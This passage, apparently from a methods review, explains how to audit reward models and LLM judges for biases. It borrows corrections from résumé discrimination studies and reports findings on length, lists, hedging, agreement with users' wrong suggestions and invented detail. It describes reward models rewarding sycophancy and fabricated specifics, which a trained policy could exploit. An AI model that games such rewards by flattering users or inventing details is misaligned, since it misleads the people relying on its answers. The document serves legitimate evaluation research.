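The ratio of the two rises, 2.00 / 1.33 = 1.5, is the ratio of the spreads. Multiplying the second group's values of $z$ by 1.5 gives −1.00 and 1.00, the same as the first group's, so there is no discrimination.

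Suppose employers also penalise the more varied group by 0.3 units. Its callback rates fall to 19 and 68 percent, or −0.87 and 0.47 in $z$. The rise is still 1.33, so the researcher again multiplies by 1.5 and gets −1.3 and 0.7. Both are 0.3 lower than the other group's values, which recovers the penalty. Without the correction, a study that used only weak applications would have found callback rates of 19 percent for the more varied group and 16 percent for the other, and concluded that employers favoured the group they were penalising.

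The method assumes that employers apply a threshold, that hidden qualities follow a normal curve (or another known shape), and that a given qualification adds the same amount to an applicant's perceived productivity in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. An employer who gives a degree less weight when the applicant is black would also produce a flatter rise, which the method would wrongly count as a wider spread of hidden qualities.

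Using several qualifications allows a partial check, because if only the spreads differ, the ratio of the rises should be the same for every qualification, such as experience, honours or language skills. Neumark also simulated one case in which a qualification counted differently for the two groups. The estimates were still centred on zero when there was no discrimination. With discrimination, they had the right sign but the wrong size.

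### What survived the correction

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé data, the correction raised the estimated penalty for a black name from 3 percentage points to 7, but it also raised the standard error from 0.6 to 4. The estimated spread was 26 percent wider for black applicants, although the data were also consistent with equal spreads.

Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, then looked for other studies with applications of varying quality. Researchers had run more than 80 field experiments since 2000, but only ten, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, had the necessary data. These are some of the results for callbacks or positive replies:

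| Group and country | Gap before correction (percentage points) | Gap after correction | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish job applicants, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (not significant) | 0.49 |
| Middle Eastern job applicants, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
| Gay male job applicants, Cyprus | −41.0 | −47.6 | 1.59 |
| Malay job applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |
| Pakistani job applicants, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (not significant) | 0.97 |
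| Moroccan renters, Spain | −13.3 | −13.6 | 0.91 |

All 13 estimates for jobs originally showed discrimination, and six still did after the correction. The correction did not overturn any of the housing results. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords may care about little besides the ability to pay, which the enquiries stated, while employers care about many things that an application leaves out.

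The count of six overstates how many of the original findings were wrong. The estimate for Pakistani applicants in Canada barely moved, but its standard error grew almost ninefold, so it was no longer statistically significant. The Malaysian result depends on one group having a spread nine times as wide as the other's. That difference is so extreme that a violated assumption seems at least as likely an explanation. The studies are better evidence that the correction can matter than that any particular employer did not discriminate.

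Audit designers can reduce the bias, even before any correction, by varying quality from the start. Neumark and Rich note that one of the housing studies did this deliberately by using a wide range of applicants.

### Crossing the feature with a known defect

An auditor can apply the same idea to an LLM judge by planting a defect, such as a factual error, in half of the responses. The judge compares every version with the same reference answer. The win rates below are invented:

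| | Sound answer | Answer with an error | Fall in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a compliment | 69% | 31% | 1.0 |
| With a compliment | 60% | 40% | 0.5 |

The compliment seems to hurt good answers and help bad ones. Under Neumark's assumptions, the ratio of the falls shows that the compliment doubles the spread, and doubling the second row's values of $z$ makes them equal to those in the first. The judge then has no average preference for compliments, but its verdicts on answers that contain them are less predictable.

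The compliment might instead make the judge less likely to penalise the error. That would be a serious bias, but we can't distinguish it from a wider spread using the four win rates alone. Testing several kinds of defect can help. If the compliment halves the effect of factual errors, missing steps and bad spelling alike, a wider spread is a reasonable explanation. If it halves only the effect of factual errors, it is probably changing how the judge treats them.

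A reward model that returns raw scores doesn't need this correction, since the auditor can calculate the spreads directly. The planted defect is still useful as a unit of measurement. If a compliment adds 0.3 points and a factual error subtracts 1.2, the auditor can say that the compliment makes up for a quarter of an error, which most readers will understand more easily than 0.3 points.

The unit works only if the model can detect the defect. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested this by having judges rate answers known to be right or wrong. On a five-point scale, right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59. When the judges could also see the correct answer, the gap grew to 3.30. A bias of 0.3 points would equal 19 percent of the smaller gap but only 9 percent of the larger one. Auditors should therefore report how they measured the quality gap along with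 the result.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

LLM judges usually rate on a short scale, and a response that already has the top rating can't gain anything from a compliment. This can create the appearance of an interaction. Suppose a compliment is worth 0.6 points to every answer, on a scale that stops at 5:

| Answer | Without the compliment | With it, if the scale had no limit | Recorded rating with it | Recorded gain |
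|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

Subtracting the gain for strong answers from the gain for weak ones, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, suggests that compliments help weak answers by 0.4 points more. The whole difference arises because strong answers can't score above the top of the scale.

The same thing can happen at the bottom of the scale. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether language models encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, with higher ratings for more encouragement. One of its two judges rarely gave a rating of 0, so ordinary control conversations averaged 1.21 with that judge and 0.29 with the other. The higher control average left less room for the test conversations to score above the controls. That judge's ratings showed a negative effect in 8 of 24 comparisons, compared with only 1 of 24 for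 the other judge. The two judges still ranked the tested models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the study relies on the ranking and treats effect sizes as specific to its main judge.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that LLM judges' ratings can bunch near the top of the scale even when quality varies, and that ties are frequent. One of its remedies is to average the ratings the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. A judge that gives a 4 a 60 percent probability and a 5 a 40 percent probability then returns 4.4. This breaks many ties, but the average still can't exceed 5.

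A *Tobit model* treats a top rating of 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the effect on an underlying scale without limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to check whether the limits of its scale had concealed effects on people's political attitudes. In its first study, hardly anyone had chosen the top answer on the item about research funding, and the estimate changed only from 0.12 to 0.13. In the second, the treatment raised the share at the top of a spending item from 3.8 to 10.7 percent, and the estimate rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Both corrections are small, but they would be larger if half the ratings were already at the top. The model also has to assume a shape, usually a normal curve, for the part of the distribution that nobody can observe.

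A simpler option is to report the share of responses at or above each rating. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) points out that splitting a scale at one cutoff reveals only one of several possible effects. A five-point scale has four cutoffs, and reporting the share at each one shows whether a compliment turns 2s into 3s or 4s into 5s.

Rounding scores to whole numbers can also produce false findings. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) looked for interactions, meaning combinations of identities that language models treat differently from what each identity alone would predict. On synthetic data with no interactions, its method raised an average of 0.09 false alarms per dataset when the answers were continuous. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire's scale was enough to create interactions, and 20 percent of the datasets then produced at least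 one false alarm, against a target of 5 percent.

A useful check on any claimed interaction is to repeat the calculation on another scale. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compares an accuracy gain from 17 to 62 percent on easy benchmark items with one from 57 to 66 percent on real data. The benchmark gain was larger when measured in percentage points, in log-odds or as the share of errors removed. But the share of that gain that failed to carry over to the real data was 79 percent in points, 80 percent in log-odds and 60 percent in errors removed, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

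Research on surveys supports the same caution. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) re-estimated more than 30,000 results from economics papers on wellbeing, allowing for the possibility that people use rating scales slightly unevenly. The effects rarely changed sign, but their statistical significance and relative sizes became unreliable. Similarly, an auditor who finds that flattery adds 0.4 rating points and formatting adds 0.2 has better evidence that both help than that flattery helps twice as much as formatting.

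### Comparing reward models

Reward models use different scales, so an effect of 0.3 points may be large for one and trivial for another. Reber and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the spread of the scores, but an auditor who does this must choose which spread to use.

To standardise an effect, it is better to divide it by the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt than by the standard deviation across the dataset. The within-prompt figure compares the feature's effect with the differences that the reward model is meant to detect, whereas the dataset figure also includes the undetermined constant for each prompt. If an effect is 0.3 points, the within-prompt standard deviation is 0.6 and the dataset standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.5 using the first and 0.2 using the second.

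Standardising can also change which model looks most biased. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test, Claude-4.5-Sonnet had by far the largest shift in points, but the small Llama model had the largest standardised shift because its scores varied less. The raw shift matters to someone using a fixed pass mark, and the standardised shift matters to someone who cares about the order of the responses. Publishing the raw effects and the standard deviations lets readers use either.

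### Many pairs from a few prompts

Score differences for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so twenty pairs from one prompt contain less information than twenty pairs from different prompts. If each prompt supplies $m$ pairs and the correlation between their differences is $\rho$, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent pairs by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

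With 50 prompts, 20 pairs for each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. The 1,000 pairs provide as much information as about 149 independent ones, and an auditor who ignores the correlation will report a margin of error 2.6 times too narrow.

Résumé studies have the same problem when one employer receives several applications, so Neumark groups the applications by advertisement when calculating standard errors. For reward models, the auditor can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each drawn prompt, recalculating the effect, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives the confidence interval.

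Kapetanovic and colleagues took this approach with their 20 texts. They called each judge 24,000 times but resampled the texts, not the calls, so the interval around Claude's average shift of −0.71 points is wide, from −1.14 to −0.25. More calls would make the average more precise for those 20 texts, but wouldn't show how the judge would treat other texts.

### Testing many features

If an auditor tests 20 features that have no effect, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent when the tests are independent. Multiplying every $p$-value by 20 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but it can miss small effects. Wang and colleagues used the same correction with a factor of 17. In an early search for possible biases, it may be enough to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, and then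 retest those features on new prompts.

Each way of summarising the scores adds to the number of tests. Someone who tries the mean, the preference rate and three cutoffs for each of 20 features has run 100 tests, even if the final paper reports only the most striking result. Choosing one main measure before scoring limits the main tests to 20, and the other measures can be reported as checks.

A result that is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons is not evidence of no effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rate applicants, they found a demographic advantage of 0.047 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The interval excludes zero, but the result was not significant after correction for 36 planned comparisons. They also ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated size. It ruled out advantages above 0.084 points,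 just below the 0.090 that earlier work had reported. This is more informative than "not significant" because it leaves open a small advantage of about half the published size.

No correction helps if each test is testing the wrong hypothesis. Rahul and colleagues give the example of a model that rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman's ratings are then 5 points from the baseline by the usual formula for distance, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}$. The two effects have simply added up, but many audits would report an interaction because 5 is more than either 3 or 4. On synthetic data without any interactions, this criterion flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations when the researchers tested it against the assumption that identity has no effect at all. Likewise, if a long and flattering answer scores higher than one that is only long or only flattering,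 the reward model may just be adding separate bonuses for length and flattery.

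## What paired audits of reward models have found

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that longer responses tended to earn higher rewards, and Sharma and colleagues found that preference models sometimes favoured answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. Later audits have tested such features by editing the text. Their results on lists and hedging are fairly easy to reconcile, but those on length seem to conflict.

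Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each of their five features and collected three human judgements per pair. They tested three LLM judges and four reward models trained on version 0.2 of a preference dataset from the developer Skywork. *One Bias After Another* covers three models from Skywork's later V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older model, DeBERTa. Wang and colleagues searched for unknown biases in a single V2 model, and *Reward Auditor* tested 26 models from many developers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) mostly analysed existing answers to scientific questions instead of editing them.

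| Study | Size | How the versions differ | Confounds addressed | Main confound left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | 100 pairs per feature, 7 models | GPT-4o rewrites both versions | Polish common to both versions | Content that changes with the feature |
| *One Bias After Another* | Up to 13,542 questions per dataset, 5 models | Fixed phrases, altered prompts, one rewrite for length | Whether the final answer is correct | Explanation added to long solutions |
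| Wang and colleagues | 17 candidate biases, 1 model | Three language models each rewrite once | Quirks of a single rewriter | Side effects common to all three |
| *Reward Auditor* | 10 edits, 26 models | Automatic edits to prompts or responses | Differences between examples, multiple testing | Edits that change which response is better |
| Hou and colleagues | 12,249 pairs, 4 LLM judges | Answers already differ | Order, citations, amount of unique content | Anything the regression leaves out |

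### Lists and bold type

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5 percent of pairs, the highest rate of the five features. People chose it about as often, so the rate isn't evidence that the models overvalue lists. It is also less certain than the other rates because the instruction for removing structure may have contained an error.

The preference for lists probably comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5 percent of the time. The rate was higher in the paired test, which the researchers suggest may be because a feature stands out more when the two responses differ in little else.

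Wang and colleagues found a narrower preference in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They had rewriters edit seven formatting features while keeping the facts and all other formatting the same. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured only bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, which may be reasonable because numbered lists suit instructions. An audit that used only the broad mixture would have missed the preference for lists, and one that used only how-to prompts would have made it look more general than it is.

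*Reward Auditor* instead tests whether an edit lowers the Bradley–Terry probability that the better of two responses wins. Converting chat responses to Markdown, a simple markup language for headings and lists, significantly lowered this probability for 9 of the 26 models. If both responses receive the same edit, a fixed bonus for formatting cancels out, so a model could strongly favour Markdown and still pass.

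By that measure, changes of wording weakened preferences more. Replacing words with synonyms significantly weakened the preferences of 20 models, and translating the responses weakened those of 22. Synonyms and translations can introduce mistakes or awkward phrases, so some of the weakening may be justified. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions.

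### Flattery and agreement

When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for flattery, people chose the more agreeable response about half the time. Reward models chose it slightly less often, while LLM judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs. The users in these prompts expressed opinions, so agreeing with them was not necessarily a mistake.

*One Bias After Another* tests whether reward models favor agreement with the user on questions that have a right answer. The researchers kept only the multiple-choice questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model gave that answer the highest score. The candidate answers stayed the same, so stylistic changes made by a rewriter can't explain the results.

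| Reward model | Chose the user's wrong suggestion | Chose the user's right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The right-hand column is a rough control. Every model answered all of its questions correctly before the change, so adding a correct suggestion should not change its answers. Yet Skywork's Llama model switched to a wrong answer 10.7 percent of the time, which suggests that adding any text to the prompt changes some answers. If these errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, about 3.6 percent of answers would land on any particular one. This effect would therefore explain only about 4 of the 31 points in the left-hand column. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would give a better estimate.

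*reward-lens* (2026), which introduces software for examining reward models, seems to contradict this. It reports that a Skywork model and ArmoRM both strongly penalise sycophancy, but the result rests on two pairs per model, and the paper treats it as evidence only of the effect's direction. Both findings could be true, since a model may penalise obvious flattery and still reward answers that follow a user's mistaken suggestion.

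### Hedging, answer order and citations

The most consistent result in *One Bias After Another* concerns hedging. The researchers compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", leaving the answer itself unchanged. They reasoned that a good reward model should rank the versions in this order:

$$\text{correct} \;\ge\; \text{correct, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{wrong, hedged} \;\ge\; \text{wrong}$$

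All five reward models violated the end of this ranking. Each was tested on four datasets, and in 19 of the 20 tests the model usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. On school mathematics, Skywork's Llama model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7 percent of the time. Hedging also made correct answers lose to direct wrong ones more often, which lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

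The hedging edit adds a fixed seven-word phrase, which makes it one of the cleaner edits in the literature, but it tests only one way of expressing doubt. The added length may also affect the scores. DeBERTa, which rewards long solutions in the same study, had by far the smallest penalty for hedging, at 9.4 points, and the extra words may have offset part of a larger penalty. Testing a neutral seven-word opening would show whether this happened.

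*reward-lens* again differs, reporting that the Skywork model penalises confident answers while ArmoRM rewards them. This comparison also uses two pairs per model, rather than the thousands of questions in *One Bias After Another*, so it is weak evidence that Skywork's models treat confidence differently.

The order of the options in a question also affected all five models. When the researchers listed the options in a sentence, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, while the other four generally did better if it came first. For Skywork's Llama model, the gap was 24.3 points on school mathematics but only 1.8 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of tasks. A single overall figure for order bias would therefore be a poor guide to the bias in any particular use.

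The same study reports that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models, but the evidence is weaker because nobody edited the responses. The researchers measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The absolute correlation between these measures and reward averaged only about 0.1, though some correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4. A response typical of a strong model may also be better, so the correlation can't separate style from quality.

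Hou and colleagues made paired edits to the reference lists of 169 pairs of research answers. Each of three edits made all four LLM judges less likely to choose an answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points: replacing the publication years with future ones, replacing them with random wrong years from the past, and shuffling the words in the titles. Swapping web addresses between references lowered their preference by only 2 to 4 points. Random past years lowered it more than future years did, even though a future publication year is an obvious error. Perhaps the past years made the sources look out of date, in which case the judges were responding to a source's apparent age as well as to the error.

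### How much disagreement is noise

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. For the reward models, this *miscalibration rate* averages 39.4 percent over the five features. Much of this disagreement would appear without any bias, so the rate is not the share of verdicts that bias has distorted.

Suppose a model chooses the version with the feature in a share $m$ of pairs, people choose it in a share $h$, and the two sets of choices are unrelated. They will then disagree in a share

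$$D = m(1-h) + h(1-m)$$

of pairs. If people split evenly, $h$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 50 percent whatever the value of $m$. A model that always picks the flattering response, one that never does and one that picks at random would all get the same result.

The table compares this benchmark with the reward models' reported rates. The paper gives exact disagreement rates for only some features. The length figure follows from the 39.4 percent average and the fact that the rates for jargon and vagueness both exceed 50 percent.

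| Feature | Models choose it | People choose it | Disagreement if choices are unrelated | Reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same | 19% | 12.6% |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 50% | 40.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 53% | Below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 49% | Over 50% |

The low figure for lists reflects close agreement, mostly because the models and people both nearly always choose the list. The high figure for jargon means that the models' choices on individual pairs matched people's no better than chance. For flattery, 40.6 percent is slightly better than chance, though this isn't apparent from the number alone.

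The human annotators' majority votes on individual pairs were also unreliable. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, so they would score ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 75 percent. The annotators scored 71.9 percent for length and 74.1 percent for flattery, though the option to declare a tie may have lowered these figures.

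This noise cannot explain why models and people prefer the longer version at different rates. Random votes pull the human rate towards 50 percent, so careful readers would probably choose the longer version even less often than 33.7 percent of the time. The 26-point gap between models and people is therefore better evidence of a length bias than the disagreement rate. To find out how much of the disagreement is human noise, an auditor could have a second group of three people judge the same pairs and measure how often the two majorities differ.

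Annotators agreed most about vagueness, at 85.7 percent, but the three annotators for that feature were the researchers themselves, because the questions required knowledge of language technology. They knew what the study was about, as the testers in early housing audits did.

### Searching for unknown biases

Researchers already suspected all the features discussed so far. Wang and colleagues instead had language models propose features. For each of 20 topics, a language model read several responses to the same prompt along with their rewards and suggested features that might explain the scores. The researchers did not mention reward models to the proposer, and they reversed the scores so that it would look for flaws. Other models then added each feature to responses. The researchers kept a feature if it tended to raise the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge, tended to prefer the response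 without it. A language model then wrote variations on the kept features, and the cycle repeated.

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the topics. They included ending with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search, and adding technical terms from psychology. In a final test on new prompts, 10 of the 17 met the standard for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest discovery was that the reward model often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search reached it by an odd route, after the proposer noticed a typo in one response:

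| Step | Candidate feature | Change in reward | How often Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so the search succeeded by moving away from its starting point. Few people would have thought to check for triple spacing, but in further tests the model favoured it on most, though not all, topics that called for conversational text. Extra spaces don't change the words, so new facts or better phrasing can't explain this preference.

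A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about plausible but fictional events. Some candidate biases involved invented evidence, so the researchers tested this directly by having the rewriters add specific falsehoods without changing the length, the tone or whether the answer refused the request. The reward rose by an average of 2.52 points, with a margin of 0.51, while Claude chose the invented version only 15.6 percent of the time. The reward model may favor specific detail, whether true or false. An auditor could separate the effect of specificity from that of falsehood by asking about real events and comparing true details with false ones.

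Using Claude as the standard limits what this search can find. If the reward model and Claude both favour a feature, the search discards it, even if people dislike it. Flattery could well be missed this way, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' LLM judges strongly favoured it. The proposer is also limited to features it can detect in the sampled responses. When the researchers planted biases in the rewards, the proposer often identified them even under heavy noise, but it did best when many of the responses had the relevant feature and many lacked it.

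In a later, smaller search, He and colleagues generated explanations for 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They tested these explanations with edited responses, then grouped similar explanations into six suspected biases.

### Why the results on length differ

The audits appear to show that reward models like length, dislike it and ignore it:

| Study | Model | Prompts | How length varies | Result for longer responses |
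|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four models trained on Skywork v0.2 data | Chat questions | Rewritten to be longer, with nothing else changed | Chosen in 60.1% of pairs |
| *One Bias After Another* | Skywork V2 and AllenAI | School mathematics | From 171 to 477 words on average, with added explanation | Correct solutions lose more often to wrong ones |
| *One Bias After Another* | Skywork V2 Llama 8B | General benchmark | Natural variation | Correlation of +0.27 with reward |
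| *Reward Auditor* | 26 models | Chat questions | Expanded into a more detailed and structured version | 4 models less confident in the better response |
| Hou and colleagues | Skywork-Critic 70B | Scientific questions | Natural variation, adjusted for citations and content | No measurable effect |

The effect of lengthening a solution depends on the reward model. In the mathematics test, each reward model compared a correct solution with a wrong one of about 184 words. Making the correct solution longer raised DeBERTa's success rate from 49.5 to 83.7 percent. DeBERTa did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, so it was mostly scoring the longer text higher. The same change lowered AllenAI's success rate from 81.2 to 56.2 percent and those of the three Skywork models by 8 to 14 points. All five models scored the same solutions, so neither the prompts nor the edit can explain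 the difference in direction.

Skywork also changed its training data between the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested and the V2 series. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sets correct responses against incorrect ones in different styles. In the easy setting, the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard setting the incorrect one does. The size of the drop between the two settings therefore shows how far style sways a model:

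| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 27B | 88.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 8B | 70.5% | 49.3% | 21.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |

Both v0.2 models in the table were among the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and both did worse than chance in the hard setting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters trained on the same data, which scored 87.6 and 42.4 percent. Those scores are almost identical to those of the Gemma model three times its size, so size does not seem to be the cause. The Llama model trained on the v0.2 data had a much smaller drop, so the underlying language model matters as well as the data.

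Even the best V2 model in the table does worse when the incorrect response is more elaborate, so V2 models seem unlikely to penalise length in general. The mathematics result may instead come from the edit itself. The rewriter nearly tripled the length of each solution, and a model that rewards a little more explanation may still penalise that much. The small language model that wrote the added text may also have introduced repetition or mistakes.

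The measured effect of length also depends on the method. The V2 Llama model penalised longer solutions in the mathematics test, but its rewards rose with length on a general benchmark. That correlation comes from the naive comparison, which also gave Reber and colleagues larger length effects than their paired method did. In *Reward Auditor*, the same V2 model's confidence in the better response increased after lengthening. This is compatible with a length penalty, because a penalty that applied equally to both responses would cancel out.

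Hou and colleagues used another measure, estimating how the choices of Skywork-Critic, an LLM judge trained to compare two responses, change when one answer is longer by one standard deviation. The estimate is −0.04 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.50 to 1.43. But the regression holds the number of citations and the amount of unique content constant. More unique content was associated with a 9.2-point higher chance of winning, and more citations with a 12.8-point lower chance. Longer answers usually contain more of both, so Skywork-Critic may still favour or penalise them overall. The estimate is closer to a content-fixed effect of length than to a total effect, and the researchers stress that it is a correlation.

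The other three LLM judges in that study favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points. When told to ignore length, each of the four judges gave the same verdict as before in at least 97 percent of comparisons, so a warning like the one in the MT-Bench prompt may do little to remove length bias.

Human preferences also varied between datasets. In the 12,249 pairs, length had no significant effect on people's choices. In the separate set of 169 pairs, an increase of one standard deviation in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21 percentage points. Every pair in the smaller set compared the same two language models, so the length effect may partly reflect a preference for one of the models. Either way, an auditor shouldn't use a human baseline from another dataset.

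Scoring Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs with the V2 models would be an easy way to help explain the disagreement. If those models also scored the longer version higher in about 60 percent of pairs, the disagreement would likely come from the mathematics prompts or the size of the edit. A much lower rate would suggest that it comes from the new training data.

### Comparing the features

| Feature | Result in reward models | Human or judge baseline | Main reason for doubt |
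|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | All five models penalise it, even in wrong answers | None | One phrase, which adds seven words |
| Invented detail | Raises one model's score by 2.52 points | Claude usually prefers the original | One model and no human ratings |
| Jargon | Chosen in 47.5% of pairs | People choose it in 20.9% | The edit may change content and length |
| Length | Older models mostly reward it; four newer ones penalise long solutions | People choose it in 33.7% of chat pairs | The direction depends on the model and the test |
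| Agreement | Models follow 24 to 63% of wrong suggestions | The right answer is known | No neutral addition to the prompt |
| Lists | Chosen in 89.5% of pairs; in a newer model, favoured only on how-to prompts | People choose them about as often | A possible error in the instructions |

The evidence on hedging is the strongest because the edit left the answer intact and several models gave the same result on thousands of questions. Lists are the feature the reward models prefer most often, but this preference is the least concerning because people like lists too.

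The percentages can't be used to rank the features by importance, because a preference rate depends partly on how strong the edit is, and the edits weren't equally strong. Turning a response into a list is all or nothing, but flattery can be mild or strong, and GPT-4o was told not to go "over the top" when adding it. Stronger flattery might have produced a different rate.

### Retraining the models

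Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the response that people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs for each feature, in some cases with additional chat data. The models became less likely to choose the version with the feature in every case, but their disagreement with people did not always fall:

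| Feature | Change in preference rate (points) | Change in disagreement (points) | 95 percent interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The models already chose flattery slightly less often than people did, and lists about as often, so retraining against either feature moved them further from people's choices. This is plausible, but both intervals include zero, so the increases could also be due to chance. The intervals may be wider than necessary, because the method treats the results before and after retraining as separate samples even though they come from the same pairs.

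GPT-4o added the features to both the training pairs and the test pairs, using the same instructions, so the reward models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon instead of jargon in general. Testing the models on pairs from a different rewriter or a human editor would show whether the improvement carries over.

*One Bias After Another* instead uses a method that needs no retraining. The researchers find the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates long solutions from short ones, and remove it before the model computes a score. This raised AllenAI's success rate on long correct solutions from 56.2 to 75.5 percent and barely changed its results on short ones. A similar correction sharply reduced the penalty for hedging. The method did not work for agreement, because making the models resist wrong suggestions also made them ignore right ones or caused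 other problems.

*Reward Auditor* also trained policies, using five reward models that had done well in its audit and five that had done badly. Each reward model was used to train one policy on clean data and another on data containing the same kinds of edits as in the audit, and GPT-5 compared the two policies' answers. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the more often the policy trained on edited data lost, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate such a correlation, and ten models is a small sample. The result also concerns the stability of rankings, so it doesn't show that a policy will learn to write longer or more flattering answers because a reward model prefers them.

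## What a measured preference does and does not show

Suppose a careful audit finds that padding an answer raises its score by 0.4 points. This difference alone doesn't show that the reward model is biased, that it rewards padding on every kind of prompt, or that any policy trained on it will become wordy. If a developer then adjusts the model and the difference disappears, that alone doesn't show that the problem is solved.

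### Choosing a standard

To call a preference a bias, the auditor needs a standard for how much the two versions' scores should differ, and the right difference is not always zero. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' length pairs, people chose the longer version only 33.7 percent of the time. If people were divided in that proportion on every pair, the Bradley–Terry formula would give the longer version a score 0.68 points lower than the shorter one's. A reward model that ignored length would then score the longer versions too high.

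Human majority preference, the obvious standard, differs between groups of people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Findeis and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct people's choices from simple written principles. A principle that put neutrality above information matched 58.0 percent of the relevant choices in the PRISM preference dataset but only 40.8 percent in the Chatbot Arena dataset. A reward model that favoured neutral answers would look right by PRISM and biased by Chatbot Arena.

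Experts can catch a false claim that most readers would miss, but they may also disagree with each other. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate the same responses with the same rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated, was between 0.09 and 0.30. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks, so collecting more ratings would not produce a standard that all three accepted.

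A stronger LLM judge is cheap enough to use on every pair, but it may share the bias under test. Bharadwaj and colleagues' LLM judges chose the more agreeable response far more often than people did, so an audit that used them as the standard would have passed a reward model that favoured flattery.

A written specification can rule out behaviour that many people enjoy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, discourages sycophancy whether or not most people prefer flattery. But a specification rarely settles which response in a given pair is better. Someone still has to judge whether "That is a really insightful question" is sycophantic or merely polite, and that brings back the disagreements among readers and experts.

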